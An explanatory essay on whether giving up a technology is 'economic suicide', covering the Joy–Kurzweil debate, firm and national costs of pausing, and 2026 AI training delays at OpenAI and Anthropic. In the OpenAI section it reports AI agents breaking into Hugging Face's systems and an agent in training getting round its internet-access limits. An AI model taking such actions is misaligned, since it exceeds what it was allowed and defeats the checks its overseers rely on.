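# The economic cost of giving up a technology, and whether broad restraint is feasible

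## What did Kurzweil mean by "economic suicide"?

Relinquishment means deliberately giving up the development of a technology or the pursuit of a kind of knowledge. In 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, proposed that humanity relinquish the most dangerous work in genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (the engineering of matter on the scale of individual atoms). The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that year that relinquishing technological advancement would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". He also thought the research was too widespread for anyone to halt. In 2023 he made a similar case against a proposed pause in artificial intelligence (AI).

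Neither man estimated the cost. Whether Kurzweil was right depends on what a firm, a country and the whole world would each lose by holding back, and on whether rivals could agree to hold back and keep to the agreement.

### Joy's proposal

In the *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) described himself as an engineer with 25 years in computing and denied being a Luddite. He thought genetic engineering might soon treat most diseases, and he listed others' hopes for nanotechnology, from cheap solar power to cures for cancer. But he worried that engineered organisms and molecule-sized robots, unlike bombs, could copy themselves, so a single accident or malicious release might grow until nobody could contain it.

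Joy also worried about who would hold this power. Nuclear weapons had required rare raw materials and secret information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes had tended to need large facilities. He expected the new technologies to need none of these, so an individual or small group with the right knowledge could do damage that previously only a state could do. He also feared that the decisive breakthrough might come suddenly, with no large and difficult last step to give warning.

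Joy considered other responses to these dangers and found them worse. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, had suggested an active shield, a kind of immune system for the living world that would destroy dangerous replicators. Joy answered that such a shield might attack the living world, and that defences against engineered organisms and robots would have side effects at least as dangerous as the threat. He also objected that colonising space would leave most people behind, and that the danger might follow the colonists. That left relinquishment, which he described as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

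Bill Joy did not specify exactly how much he wanted to give up. He called golden rice, a crop with added vitamin A, probably a good thing if its makers took proper care, and he wrote of verifying the relinquishment of "certain" technologies within the three fields. Both remarks suggest that he did not want to close the fields entirely, but Kurzweil read him as asking for the wholesale abandonment of areas such as nanotechnology.

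Joy cited the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent. By his account, the country concluded that it would be safer without them, because they would take enormous effort to create and then be easy for rogue nations or terrorists to copy. International conventions of 1972 and 1993 then extended the renunciation to other countries and to chemical weapons. He admitted that his own proposal was harder, because corporations were developing the new technologies for sale, whereas governments had developed the weapons of the twentieth century in their own laboratories. Inspectors would have to enter ordinary businesses on an unprecedented scale, which would compromise privacy and trade secrets. Joy considered this difficult but not unsolvable, and he wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct and report violations even at great personal sacrifice.

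Joy acknowledged that restraint would have an economic cost. He called the new inventions "the most phenomenally lucrative ever seen" and named financial reward and global competition among the forces pushing them forward. He answered that people's material needs are limited and that some knowledge is too dangerous to pursue. Joy and Kurzweil agreed that competition was driving the work, but Joy thought it could lead to an arms race that would be very hard to end, while Kurzweil saw it as a reason why no one could afford to stop.

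### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil replied to Joy in October 2000 in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He took the dangers seriously. He had helped bring them to Joy's attention, and in public debates he often defended Joy against people who thought self-replicating machines were impossible. But he rejected Joy's remedy for four reasons, which he did not separate but which rest on different facts.

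Kurzweil used the phrase "economic suicide" in an argument about competition. He called the accelerating technologies "roads paved with gold" and wrote that, in a competitive environment, going down them was an economic imperative. In the next sentence, he wrote that giving up "technological advancement" would be economic suicide. This claim depends on competition. A company that refuses a better process suffers because other companies adopt it and take its customers, which would not happen if no company adopted it. Kurzweil applied the claim to nations but did not write that relinquishment would be suicide for the world. He was also writing about technological advancement in general, which is much more than Joy had asked anyone to give up.

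Kurzweil next argued that good and bad uses of technology share the same tools. He quoted, with some discomfort, Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose letter bombs had killed three people. Kaczynski had written that modern technology is a single system. Medicine, for example, depends on chemistry, physics, biology and computer science, and on expensive equipment that only a rich and technically advanced society can supply. Kurzweil accepted this description but not Kaczynski's wish to abolish the system. A laboratory that can engineer a treatment for cancer can also engineer a pathogen, so a ban that prevented the pathogen would also prevent the treatment. Joy himself had made a similar point when he wrote that the new technologies do not divide cleanly into commercial and military uses.

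Kurzweil also argued that there was no single nanotechnology programme for a government to cancel. He saw nanotechnology as the inevitable result of a trend toward miniaturisation across all technology, and "myriad projects with diverse goals" were pursuing it. This claim is about feasibility, and it could be true even if stopping cost nothing.

Finally, Kurzweil predicted that a ban on a broad field would drive the work underground, where it would continue without ethics or regulation and leave terrorists with a monopoly on deadly expertise. This is hard to reconcile with what he had accepted from Kaczynski. If advanced technology needs a rich society's laboratories, suppliers and trained specialists, outlaws without them should make slow progress. The prediction depends on Joy's opposite assumption, that knowledge alone will be enough. How far knowledge alone is enough may vary widely between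 technologies, so the record of actual bans is a better guide than the general argument.

Together, the four grounds make a stronger case than the slogan does. Competition gives each party a reason to continue, and because dangerous and useful work share tools, stopping one would also mean losing some of the other. If research is scattered and can be hidden, the parties cannot easily escape this problem by all stopping at once. The word "suicide" therefore depends on a judgement about politics and enforcement, that a joint halt would fail.

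### Which things to relinquish

Kurzweil accepted fine-grained relinquishment, which means giving up specified dangerous designs or experiments while the field goes on. He said that he and Joy disagreed about the "granularity" of relinquishment. He considered broad relinquishment, or giving up whole fields such as nanotechnology, untenable for the reasons above. He also thought that renouncing all modern technology, as Kaczynski wanted, was neither desirable nor feasible.

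His main example was an ethical guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation founded by Drexler. It would ask nanotechnologists not to develop physical entities that can replicate themselves in a natural environment. A second example was a ban on self-replicating entities that carry their own instructions for replication. In a design that the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle called the Broadcast Architecture, each machine would have to get those instructions from a secure central server, whose operators could refuse to send them. Manufacturers could still use machines that copy themselves, but only under supervision. Kurzweil also wanted regulators, technical defences and computer-assisted police surveillance.

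Kurzweil pointed to computer viruses, a form of self-replicating entity that was only a few decades old, as evidence that defences can keep pace. He estimated that the damage they do is much less than a tenth of 1 percent of the benefit of the computers and networks that carry them, but gave no source for the figure. Joy had already explained that he found little comfort in the comparison because uncontrolled copying of organisms or nanomachines would do damage in the physical world, whereas computer viruses disable machines. Kurzweil conceded the difference but argued that a deadlier threat would provoke a far more vigorous defence. That is a forecast about how people would react, and the history of computer viruses cannot confirm it.

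The philosopher Max More, who was on Kurzweil's side, also criticised the narrow version in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), the Extropy Institute's reply to Joy. The institute favoured using technology to overcome human limits. More welcomed fine-grained rules but expected less cautious or less benevolent developers to ignore them. He concluded that open societies should speed up to have the best defences. If he is right, narrow limits reduce accidents among developers who obey them but do little to restrain the rest.

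### Three kinds of economic cost

Suppose that Sun, Joy's company, had announced in 2000 that it was ending all its research while its competitors continued theirs. Investors who expected customers to leave for newer machines would probably have sold their Sun shares, because a share price reflects a company's expected future earnings. If every computer company had stopped its research on the same day, Sun would not have lost those customers to a better-equipped rival.

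Joy hoped that people could agree "as a species" on what to give up, and he had not proposed that any company stop alone. But the precedent he admired most was a country acting alone, so it is fair to ask what the first party to stop would lose.

Sun's actual history is only loosely comparable. When Joy left in September 2003, Information Age (2003) reported that the news had prompted investors to sell Sun shares and heightened fears that the company was losing ground to IBM, HP and Dell. It also credited Joy with driving a strategy led by research and development. Investors' worries about a company known for its research suggest that research alone does not protect a firm, but the episode does not show how much Sun would have lost by abandoning it.

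"Economic suicide" can mean at least three things. One is **forgone gain**, the benefit people lose by giving up a technology, whatever their rivals do. Kurzweil had this in mind when he asked whether anyone would tell cancer patients that all bioengineered treatments were cancelled. Another is **relative loss**, the market share, income or power that passes to rivals who don't give the technology up. The third is **collapse**, in which the firm fails or the economy breaks down, and only this sense fits the literal meaning of "suicide".

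An example with invented numbers shows how they differ. Two firms, A and B, each sell 100 a year. A new technology would enlarge the market, and if only one firm developed it, that firm would also take customers from the other.

| | A's sales | B's sales |
|---|---|---|
| Both develop the technology | 130 | 130 |
| Both stop | 100 | 100 |
| Only A stops | 40 | 220 |

If both firms stop, each sells 30 less than it could have, which is the forgone gain. If A stops alone, it sells 90 less, which is the same 30 plus a relative loss of 60 to B. If A has fixed costs of 50 a year, it comfortably survives a joint halt but goes bankrupt if it halts alone. Coordinated restraint, in which all or most of the capable parties hold back together, therefore removes the relative loss, but the forgone gain remains. It usually also removes the danger of collapse, although a firm that had borrowed heavily against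 the expected growth could still fail.

Each kind of cost needs different evidence. Judging a relative loss requires knowing what happened to firms and countries that fell behind, and how easily they caught up. Collapse is harder to show, since a country can grow more slowly than its neighbours for decades without its economy breaking down. More's essay makes both of the milder claims separately. He warned that "unilateral relinquishment means unilateral disarmament", which is a military relative loss, and he also objected that billions of people would go on suffering from diseases that the new technologies might cure. The second objection would apply even if every government signed and kept an agreement.

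The size of the forgone gain depends on how quickly the benefits would have arrived. Kurzweil held that technical change speeds up exponentially, and he forecast that the twenty-first century would bring as much progress as 20,000 years at the pace of 2000. On that forecast, even a brief halt would forgo very large gains. He restated the "economic suicide" claim in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* (2001), an exchange in *Technology Review* with Michael Dertouzos, the director of the computer science laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Dertouzos also opposed relinquishment, because he thought people predict the effects of technologies too poorly to know which ones to give up. But he doubted that faster chips mean proportionally better lives. He argued that word processors running on millions of transistors had not made anyone a better writer than Socrates or Descartes, and that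 technology helps only when it matches people's ability to use it for human purposes. His examples are anecdotal, and Kurzweil could have cited antibiotics as a counterexample. Still, Dertouzos was right that growth in computer power does not measure what people would lose if that growth stopped.

### The pause letter of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, a language model OpenAI had released that month. In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, Kurzweil (2023) explained why he had not signed. He found the criterion of being more powerful than GPT-4 "too vague to be practical". He also saw a serious coordination problem, since those who paused "may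 fall far behind corporations or nations that disagree". And he did not want to hold up work on medicine, education and renewable energy.

The second reason is relative loss and the third is forgone gain. Kurzweil no longer predicted collapse, and "may fall far behind" is a much milder prediction than suicide, as one would expect when the letter proposed a six-month delay rather than the end of a field. It asked all laboratories to stop, so Kurzweil's worry was that only some would comply. He said a "more tailored" approach could meet the signers' concerns without compromising vital research, and he mentioned the ethical guidelines he had helped create at a 2017 conference at Asilomar. But he named no particular kind of AI system or experiment to give up, whereas in 2000 he had named a specific physical property, replication in the wild.

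Three terms from this dispute recur in every later proposal to slow AI. Training produces a model by having computers adjust its internal numbers, often many billions of them, over a vast quantity of examples until its outputs improve. Compute is the computing power a developer uses to train a model or, afterwards, to run it for customers. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time, as GPT-4 was in the spring of 2023. The letter concerned only the training of new models, so OpenAI could have complied and still sold access to GPT-4 throughout the six months, while delaying the training of a more powerful successor.

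## What does a firm lose by stopping while rivals continue?

A firm loses almost nothing on the first day of a pause, because its products still work and its customers have nothing better to move to. The losses begin when a rival releases something better, so they depend first on how far ahead the firm was when it stopped. After that, they depend on how easily customers can switch, whether researchers stay, and what investors and lenders charge for their money. The firm reduces these losses by saving on research and copying what it can from the rivals who continued.

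Frontier AI is a good case for weighing these costs. Two of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, held back work during 2026. That October, Anthropic published its accounts in the prospectus required before it could sell shares to the public.

### Customers, staff and capital

An AI developer's customers can leave quickly. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) reported in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* that five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many customers had no long-term contract. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss*, about 80 percent of revenue in the first half of the year was usage-based, so the customers who supplied it can stop paying when they stop using the models.

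These customers also want the newest models. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports from the prospectus that models less than six months old brought in more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter. A six-month pause would probably cost Anthropic less than that share, because customers move to a new Claude model when Anthropic offers one, and many would have kept using the old one if no rival had offered anything better, though rivals usually do. The article also notes that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has led the market for long, which suggests that a firm can lose the lead and win it back.

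Stopping could make it harder or easier for a firm to keep and recruit staff. Anthropic's prospectus listed failure to keep key staff as a risk, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, and researchers who want to build the most capable models may well leave a firm that has stopped building them. But Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in 2026 for the opposite reason, accusing it and OpenAI of racing towards a self-improving superintelligence, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) recounted. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks caution helps with recruitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that many of the company's hires came because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He has an interest in making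 this claim and gave no figures. Caution could plausibly help recruitment during a short delay, but a permanent end to research would leave most of those hires with nothing to do.

Access to capital matters most to a firm that spends more than it earns. According to Muppidi and Hirsch, in June 2026 Anthropic held roughly $132 billion in cash or investments it could quickly sell, so it could have paused for months without raising money. OpenAI had less room to pause. It took in $13.07 billion and spent $34 billion in 2025, according to leaked accounts that Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* treats as reported rather than officially filed. A firm that covers such losses with new investment has to persuade investors that it will grow. If a pause makes them doubt that, they will want a larger share of the company for the same money, and lenders can ask for more interest. Even Anthropic's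 bonds were rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi.

### Business stealing and knowledge spillovers

Economists have measured two of these effects across many industries. Business stealing occurs when a firm's research wins customers who would otherwise have bought from a competitor. A knowledge spillover is the benefit others get from research they did not fund, for example when engineers read a rival's patents or take its product apart. A firm that stops while others continue loses customers through business stealing but still benefits from spillovers.

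Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen separated the two effects in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013). They followed about 700 American companies from 1981 to 2001 and measured how much each pair overlapped in the fields where they patented and in the industries where they sold. The two measures often differ. IBM and Intel, for example, patented in similar fields but sold mostly different things. The economists could therefore estimate separately how a firm was affected when companies with similar technology did more research and when its competitors did. A promising new field might raise everyone's research and profits at once, which would look like a spillover. To address this, they used changes in federal and state tax credits, which made research cheaper for some firms than for others regardless of how promising the field was.

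Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen found that more research by competitors lowered a firm's stock-market value, but more research by firms working on similar technologies raised it by a larger amount. They estimated that an extra dollar of research earned about 21 cents a year for the firm that spent it and about 55 cents for the economy as a whole.

On these figures, a firm that trims its research gives up a good investment, but most of the loss falls on other people. Part of the 21 cents is business taken from competitors, which a firm would not lose if all firms trimmed together. The estimates cover small changes in research budgets, averaged over two decades and many industries, so we can't infer from them what happens to a firm that stops completely. Such a firm might still copy, but it would need to keep people who understand what its rivals are doing. Copying seems to be fast in AI.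 According to Yeni Şafak, the research institute Epoch AI estimates that freely downloadable models are only about four months behind closed ones.

The cost of stopping also depends on how close the rivals are. Philippe Aghion, Nicholas Bloom, Richard Blundell and colleagues studied this in *Competition and Innovation* (2005), using data on 311 British listed firms from 1973 to 1994. They counted patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and treated thin profit margins in an industry as a sign of strong competition. Patenting rose with competition up to a point, then fell.

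Aghion and colleagues argue that the effect of competition on innovation depends on whether a firm is level with its rivals or behind them. When two firms are level and compete hard, neither earns much by standing still, so both have a strong incentive to get ahead. Strong competition discourages a firm that has fallen behind, because innovating may only bring it level with a tough rival and earn it little. This suggests that a firm loses most by pausing in a close race. If it loses its place, it may decide that catching up is not worth the money, and a temporary halt could become permanent. This is an inference from the theory, since they studied patents rather than pauses.

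### An example with a three-month lead

Suppose a firm earns 10 a month while its model is the best on the market and 1 a month while a rival's is better. Both figures are profits before training costs of 4 a month. The firm is three months ahead, so the rival needs three months of training to match the firm's current model. Both firms improve at the same speed while they are training. All the numbers are invented. The table covers the twelve months from the start of the pause.

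| | No pause | Two-month pause | Six-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months ahead | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| Profit before training costs | 120 | 120 | 39 |
| Training costs | 48 | 40 | 24 |
| Profit after training costs | 72 | 80 | 15 |

The two-month pause makes the firm 8 richer because the firm saves two months of training and never falls behind. But the pause uses up most of its lead, leaving it only one month ahead, so a second pause of the same length would put it behind.

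In the six-month pause, the rival overtakes the firm after three months. When the firm starts training again, it is three months behind, and it stays there because both now improve at the same speed. It loses 81 in profit over the year and saves 24 in training costs, so it is 57 worse off. A pause of up to three months loses no profit, but one just a day longer loses almost all of the 81. The length of a firm's lead therefore matters more than its monthly profit in deciding how long to stop, but the firm can only guess at its lead because it cannot see its rivals' unreleased work.

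The firm could try to recover by training at double speed for the last six months, at double the cost. It would catch up with its rival nine months into the year and regain its three-month lead by the end. Its profit for the year would be 18, only slightly more than the 15 it would earn without catching up, but it would start the next year ahead. If it could reach the same speed at the ordinary cost, by copying what the rival had already worked out, its profit would be 42, still 30 less than if it had never paused.

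The firm makes a profit in all these cases, so none of them is a collapse. But if it also owed 20 a year under contracts it could not cancel, the six-month pause without a recovery would end in a loss of 5.

A drop from 10 to 1 is harsher than anything in Anthropic's recent results. thezvi judged that Anthropic's models went through a rough patch in practical quality in the third quarter of 2026, compared with models from OpenAI and others. Anthropic's revenue still grew by about 45 percent that quarter, down from about 145 percent the quarter before. Being behind probably slowed its growth, though there may have been other causes, but it did not lose the customers it already had. In a market growing this fast, a firm can lose share and still sell more every month. The example better fits a mature market, where firms gain customers mostly by taking them from rivals.

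### What an AI firm spends on training

Training costs are large in real life, as they are in the example. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, or 27 percent of the total. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost at most $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, about two-thirds, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models.

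Revenue in the same six months was $16.29 billion. Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar after the cost of serving customers, or 66 cents after also subtracting marketing and the fees it pays to partners. Its operating loss was $693 million. If it had stopped all training and research and kept every customer, it would have made an operating profit of more than $5 billion. A firm could make a lot of money this way until its customers left for rivals' newer models.

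Much of the saving would be only nominal, however. Anthropic has promised to pay Google $111 billion and Amazon $110 billion for computing over the coming years "regardless of actual usage", according to press reports on the prospectus quoted by thezvi. If it trains less, it still owes the money, and it gains spare capacity whose value depends on whether it has another use for it.

Anthropic could currently use computers freed by a pause in training to serve customers, because it runs training, research and customer service on one pool of machines and has told investors that customers want more than it can supply. In the first half of 2026 it earned nearly $7 of revenue for each dollar of compute spent on paying customers. Moving machines from training to customers would not bring in $7 for every dollar, since the unserved customers may be the ones least willing to pay. Still, a pause costs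 less during a shortage of compute than during a glut. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) argues from the same accounts that slower development need not be bad for shareholders, because the company could earn more from the models it already has. Others have said that a joint slowdown would ease firms' finances, although *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race* (Hsiao, 2026) found no public evidence that this was the motive for the calls to slow down.

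### OpenAI's pauses and its revenue

OpenAI paused the training or release of its models more than once in 2026. In July a group of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September an agent in training got round the limits on its internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). On 28 September it halted the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns (KTVU, *Anthropic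 CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*).

Shelving a finished model that customers were about to buy should reduce sales sooner than stopping the training of a future model, which doesn't affect this month's revenue. OpenAI's revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter to about $10 billion in the third, which included the August pause, according to press figures in the German market report *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026). That growth is weak evidence of what the pause cost, because the models OpenAI was selling that summer had finished training before the pause began.

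October and November are more informative. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by AskTraders, OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue (its current rate of sales scaled to a full year) of about $50 billion. This was roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below its target. The newspaper's sources partly blamed a slow start for GPT-6.2, the next model OpenAI released.

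The trend is unclear because Axios had reported on 29 September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, also citing unnamed sources (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, 2026). If both reports used the same measure, OpenAI's revenue fell by more than a quarter in two months, yet the *Journal*'s sources described those months as flat. OpenAI has confirmed neither figure.

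The lower figure, $50 billion, fits the other evidence better. Revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter is a rate of $40 billion a year. That rate could have reached $50 billion by the end of September, but it would have had to climb very steeply to reach $70 billion. Világgazdaság also relayed a report that OpenAI expected revenue of $35 billion for the whole of 2026. OpenAI took in roughly $5 billion in the first quarter. If it earned at a rate of $50 billion a year in the last quarter, the year's revenue would be about $34 billion, compared with about $39 billion at a rate of $70 billion. Axios's sources may have counted signed contracts that had not yet produced any sales, since companies define recurring revenue differently.

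If the lower figure is right, OpenAI's growth stopped at about the time it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. That would fit with OpenAI losing customers because it held back the model, but other events in the same weeks could also explain it. UA.News' *Spending on AI tokens rose only 1.5% in August–September* reports that OpenAI halved what it charges software developers for two of its models in September, so customers had to use those models twice as much to bring in the same revenue. Companies were also setting AI budgets for their employees and sending simple jobs to cheaper models. And on 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which thezvi still considered clearly the best available model a month later. OpenAI might have lost customers to it even with GPT-6.1 Astra on sale.

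Investors had become less generous by then. OpenAI lowered the valuation at which it was seeking money from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, and in early December it was still struggling to complete the deal. Anthropic's expected valuation had also fallen during the autumn, from $2 trillion to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion. Most of the change in mood probably came from doubts about the whole industry.

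### Anthropic's delay and its share price

From February to June 2026, Anthropic kept Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for the public, off general sale. Amodei later wrote that this had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to *Same Song, New Ticker* on the critical blog Tech Trenches. Yet Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, even though Mythos was off general sale for most of it. As in the example of the two-month pause, Anthropic lost some of its lead but kept its customers. It is unclear whether the shorter lead contributed to Anthropic's rough third quarter, which thezvi attributed to customers' dislike of several Claude models and to Anthropic's rules on storing customer data.

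On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model acquires its general abilities. He said that Anthropic wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches human intentions), and that no particular incident had prompted the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

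Anthropic continued smaller research projects, which Amodei expected to make up for part of the delay, and moved dozens of engineers from improving the models' abilities to safety and security, as UA.News described. It therefore saved little on salaries. Stopping all research for six weeks would have freed about $1.4 billion worth of compute at the rate of the first half of the year, but some research continued, so the real figure must be much lower. Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date, so outsiders could not check how long the delay was. The blog accepted that Anthropic had probably moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

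Kurzweil had imagined that a company's shares would fall by 90 percent if it gave up technological progress. On the day of Amodei's announcement, Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 percent, from $91.88 to $106.45. By 4 December they had reached $126.00, their highest close since the listing.

Several other things pushed the price up that week. MSCI, a company whose share indexes many investment funds copy, added Anthropic to its global indexes at the close on 30 November, so those funds had to buy its shares. The investment bank Baird published its first assessment of the company the same day and set a target of $125 a share, according to UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut*. On 3 December Nasdaq announced that Anthropic would join its index of 100 large companies, and JPMorgan expected funds to buy more than $12 billion of shares as a result, according to the German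 report *Anthropic Aktie* (2026). The news about OpenAI's revenue came out that evening, and some investors may have read it as good news for Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor.

The share price was also volatile before the announcement. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they traded as high as $115.10 on the first day and as low as $73.85 on 25 November, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. The recovery had started before Amodei published his essay. There were only six days of trading before the announcement and five from then to 4 December, too few to reliably separate the effect of the delay from ordinary movement in a new share.

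The delay was also partly known already. Anthropic had written in its October prospectus that it had recently put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month", and had warned that safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors. Investors who read the prospectus knew this before they bought, so the share price may already have reflected the cost. The shares had no public price in October, so there is no market record of investors' first reaction.

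At least one major rival was slowing down too. OpenAI had shelved a model two months earlier, and on the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders published their own call for limits on how capable AI may become. If investors believed OpenAI's leaders, they had less reason to fear that Anthropic would fall behind. The share price would then reflect a delay that OpenAI partly shared, which should cost a firm less than stopping alone.

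Kurzweil imagined a company giving up progress, whereas Anthropic only postponed one training run by six weeks, and it had released two new models three weeks before the announcement. The rise in its shares is some evidence that investors don't punish every deliberate delay. A firm that announced it would never train another model could still lose most of its value, because its customers would know by when they needed to leave.

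## What does a country lose by giving up a technology?

A country may lose much less by giving up a technology than the firms in it do. A firm that stops improving its products can lose its customers to rivals, but a country's residents mostly stay, and they can often buy from abroad what their own firms no longer make.

A country's loss depends on whether it gives up inventing a technology, producing it or using it. Most countries have never designed or built a large airliner, but their people still fly, because their airlines buy planes from Boeing or Airbus. These countries go without the wages and profits of aircraft manufacturing and depend on foreign sellers. A country that banned flying would lose far more, because every business that relies on air travel would suffer. Kurzweil did not separate these choices when he wrote of economic suicide for nations. Joy mainly wanted to limit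 invention, and if only one country did that, its people could still buy what others invented.

### How a technology adds to growth

A country's output can grow because people work more hours, because firms add machines and buildings, or because the same hours and machines produce more than before. Economists call growth of the last kind growth in total factor productivity, and better technology is a large part of it. The standard calculation is:

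growth in output = *a* × growth in capital + (1 − *a*) × growth in labour + growth in total factor productivity

Here *a* is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, often about a third. At that share, capital growth of 2.4 percent a year adds 0.8 points to output growth, and labour growth of 0.6 percent adds 0.4 points. If output grows by 2 percent, the remaining 0.8 points are growth in total factor productivity. Because economists calculate it as a remainder, it also includes better management and any errors in measuring output, capital or labour.

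Suppose an economy would grow by 2 percent a year without a new technology and by 2.5 percent with it. The table shows output for a country that starts at 100.

| | After 10 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts the technology at once | 128.0 | 343.7 |
| Adopts it five years late | 124.9 | 335.4 |
| Never adopts it | 121.9 | 269.2 |

After 10 years, the country that never adopts the technology is about 5 percent poorer than it could have been, and after 50 years it is 22 percent poorer. That is a large forgone gain, but the country is still 2.7 times as rich after 50 years as when it started. With the technology, it could have reached that level in 40 years.

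A country that adopts the technology five years late has about 2.4 percent less output than one that adopts on time, and the gap stays the same size because both then grow at the same rate. The late adopter might close the gap by copying what others have worked out. If it grew by 3 percent a year for the first five years after adopting, it would almost catch up by the tenth year. The output it lost along the way would still add up to about 14 percent of its output in the starting year.

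The example assumes that the technology keeps adding half a point to growth for 50 years. If its contribution ended after 20 years, the loss from never adopting it would stop growing at about 9 percent. The example also assumes that nothing else can do the same job. A country that gives up one way of making electricity can use another and lose only the difference between the two.

### Technology from abroad

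Much of the technology that raises a country's productivity comes from other countries. Eaton and Kortum (1994), in *International Patenting and Technology Diffusion*, used data on where inventors took out patents to estimate how ideas spread. Inventors pay for a patent in each country where they file, so their choice of countries shows where they expect others to use the idea. Eaton and Kortum estimated that about half of American productivity growth came from foreign technology. A later version, *International technology diffusion*, estimated the share for France at 87 percent.

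In Eaton and Kortum's model, all countries eventually grow at the same rate, and a country's productivity relative to the others depends on how quickly it adopts ideas. If the model is right, a country that invents little but adopts quickly can be richer than one that invents a lot but adopts slowly. The United States still could not count on keeping half its growth if it stopped all its research, because foreign researchers build on American work and would also slow down. A small country that stopped would have much less effect on what the rest of the world invents.

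In *International R&D Spillovers*, Coe and Helpman (1995) compared the productivity of 21 rich countries and Israel from 1971 to 1990 with each country's total past spending on research and that of its trading partners. Foreign research raised productivity at home, and did so more in countries that were more open to trade. The effect was particularly large in the smaller countries. In the working paper, Coe and Helpman reported that about a quarter of the benefit of research in the seven largest economies went to their trading partners.

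These estimates suggest that a small, open country loses relatively little by leaving research to others, while a large one gives up benefits it would mostly have kept. The estimates rest on comparisons between countries that differ in many other ways. Coe, Helpman and Hoffmaister (2009), in *International R&D Spillovers and Institutions*, repeated the analysis allowing for differences in education and got similar results. They also found that the size of the spillovers depends on a country's institutions, such as its patent protection.

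A country that can buy a technology from abroad may still take a long time to adopt it. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and estimated that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. Newer technologies spread faster. By their estimate, differences in adoption account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

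What a country gains from a technology depends on how much people use it as well as when it arrives, since a country with one railway line has adopted railways but gets little from them. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, Comin and Mestieri estimated separately when 25 technologies reached each of 139 countries and how intensively people there used them. They concluded that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they get a technology, but have fallen further behind in how much they use it. This gap in use helps to explain why incomes have diverged even though the technologies have arrived almost everywhere.

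*World Technology Usage Lags*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, measures how many years ago Americans used a technology as intensively as people in another country do now. For ten technologies in 185 countries, this lag was often about as long as the country's lag behind the United States in income.

Most of these countries did not choose to adopt technology late. Poverty, war and bad government delay new technology and also keep incomes down in other ways, so we cannot use the studies to estimate how much a rich country would lose by deliberately refusing one technology. Cases where a government did refuse a technology are better evidence, although each covers a narrower question.

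### Giving up production

Before 2011, Germany produced about a quarter of its electricity from nuclear power. After the accident at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, the government shut eight of the country's seventeen reactors and decided to close the rest in stages. The last three closed in April 2023.

In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2022) estimated that closing the reactors cost between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. They trained a model on hourly power station records to predict how much each station would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants replaced most of the lost power, and most of the cost came from deaths caused by air pollution.

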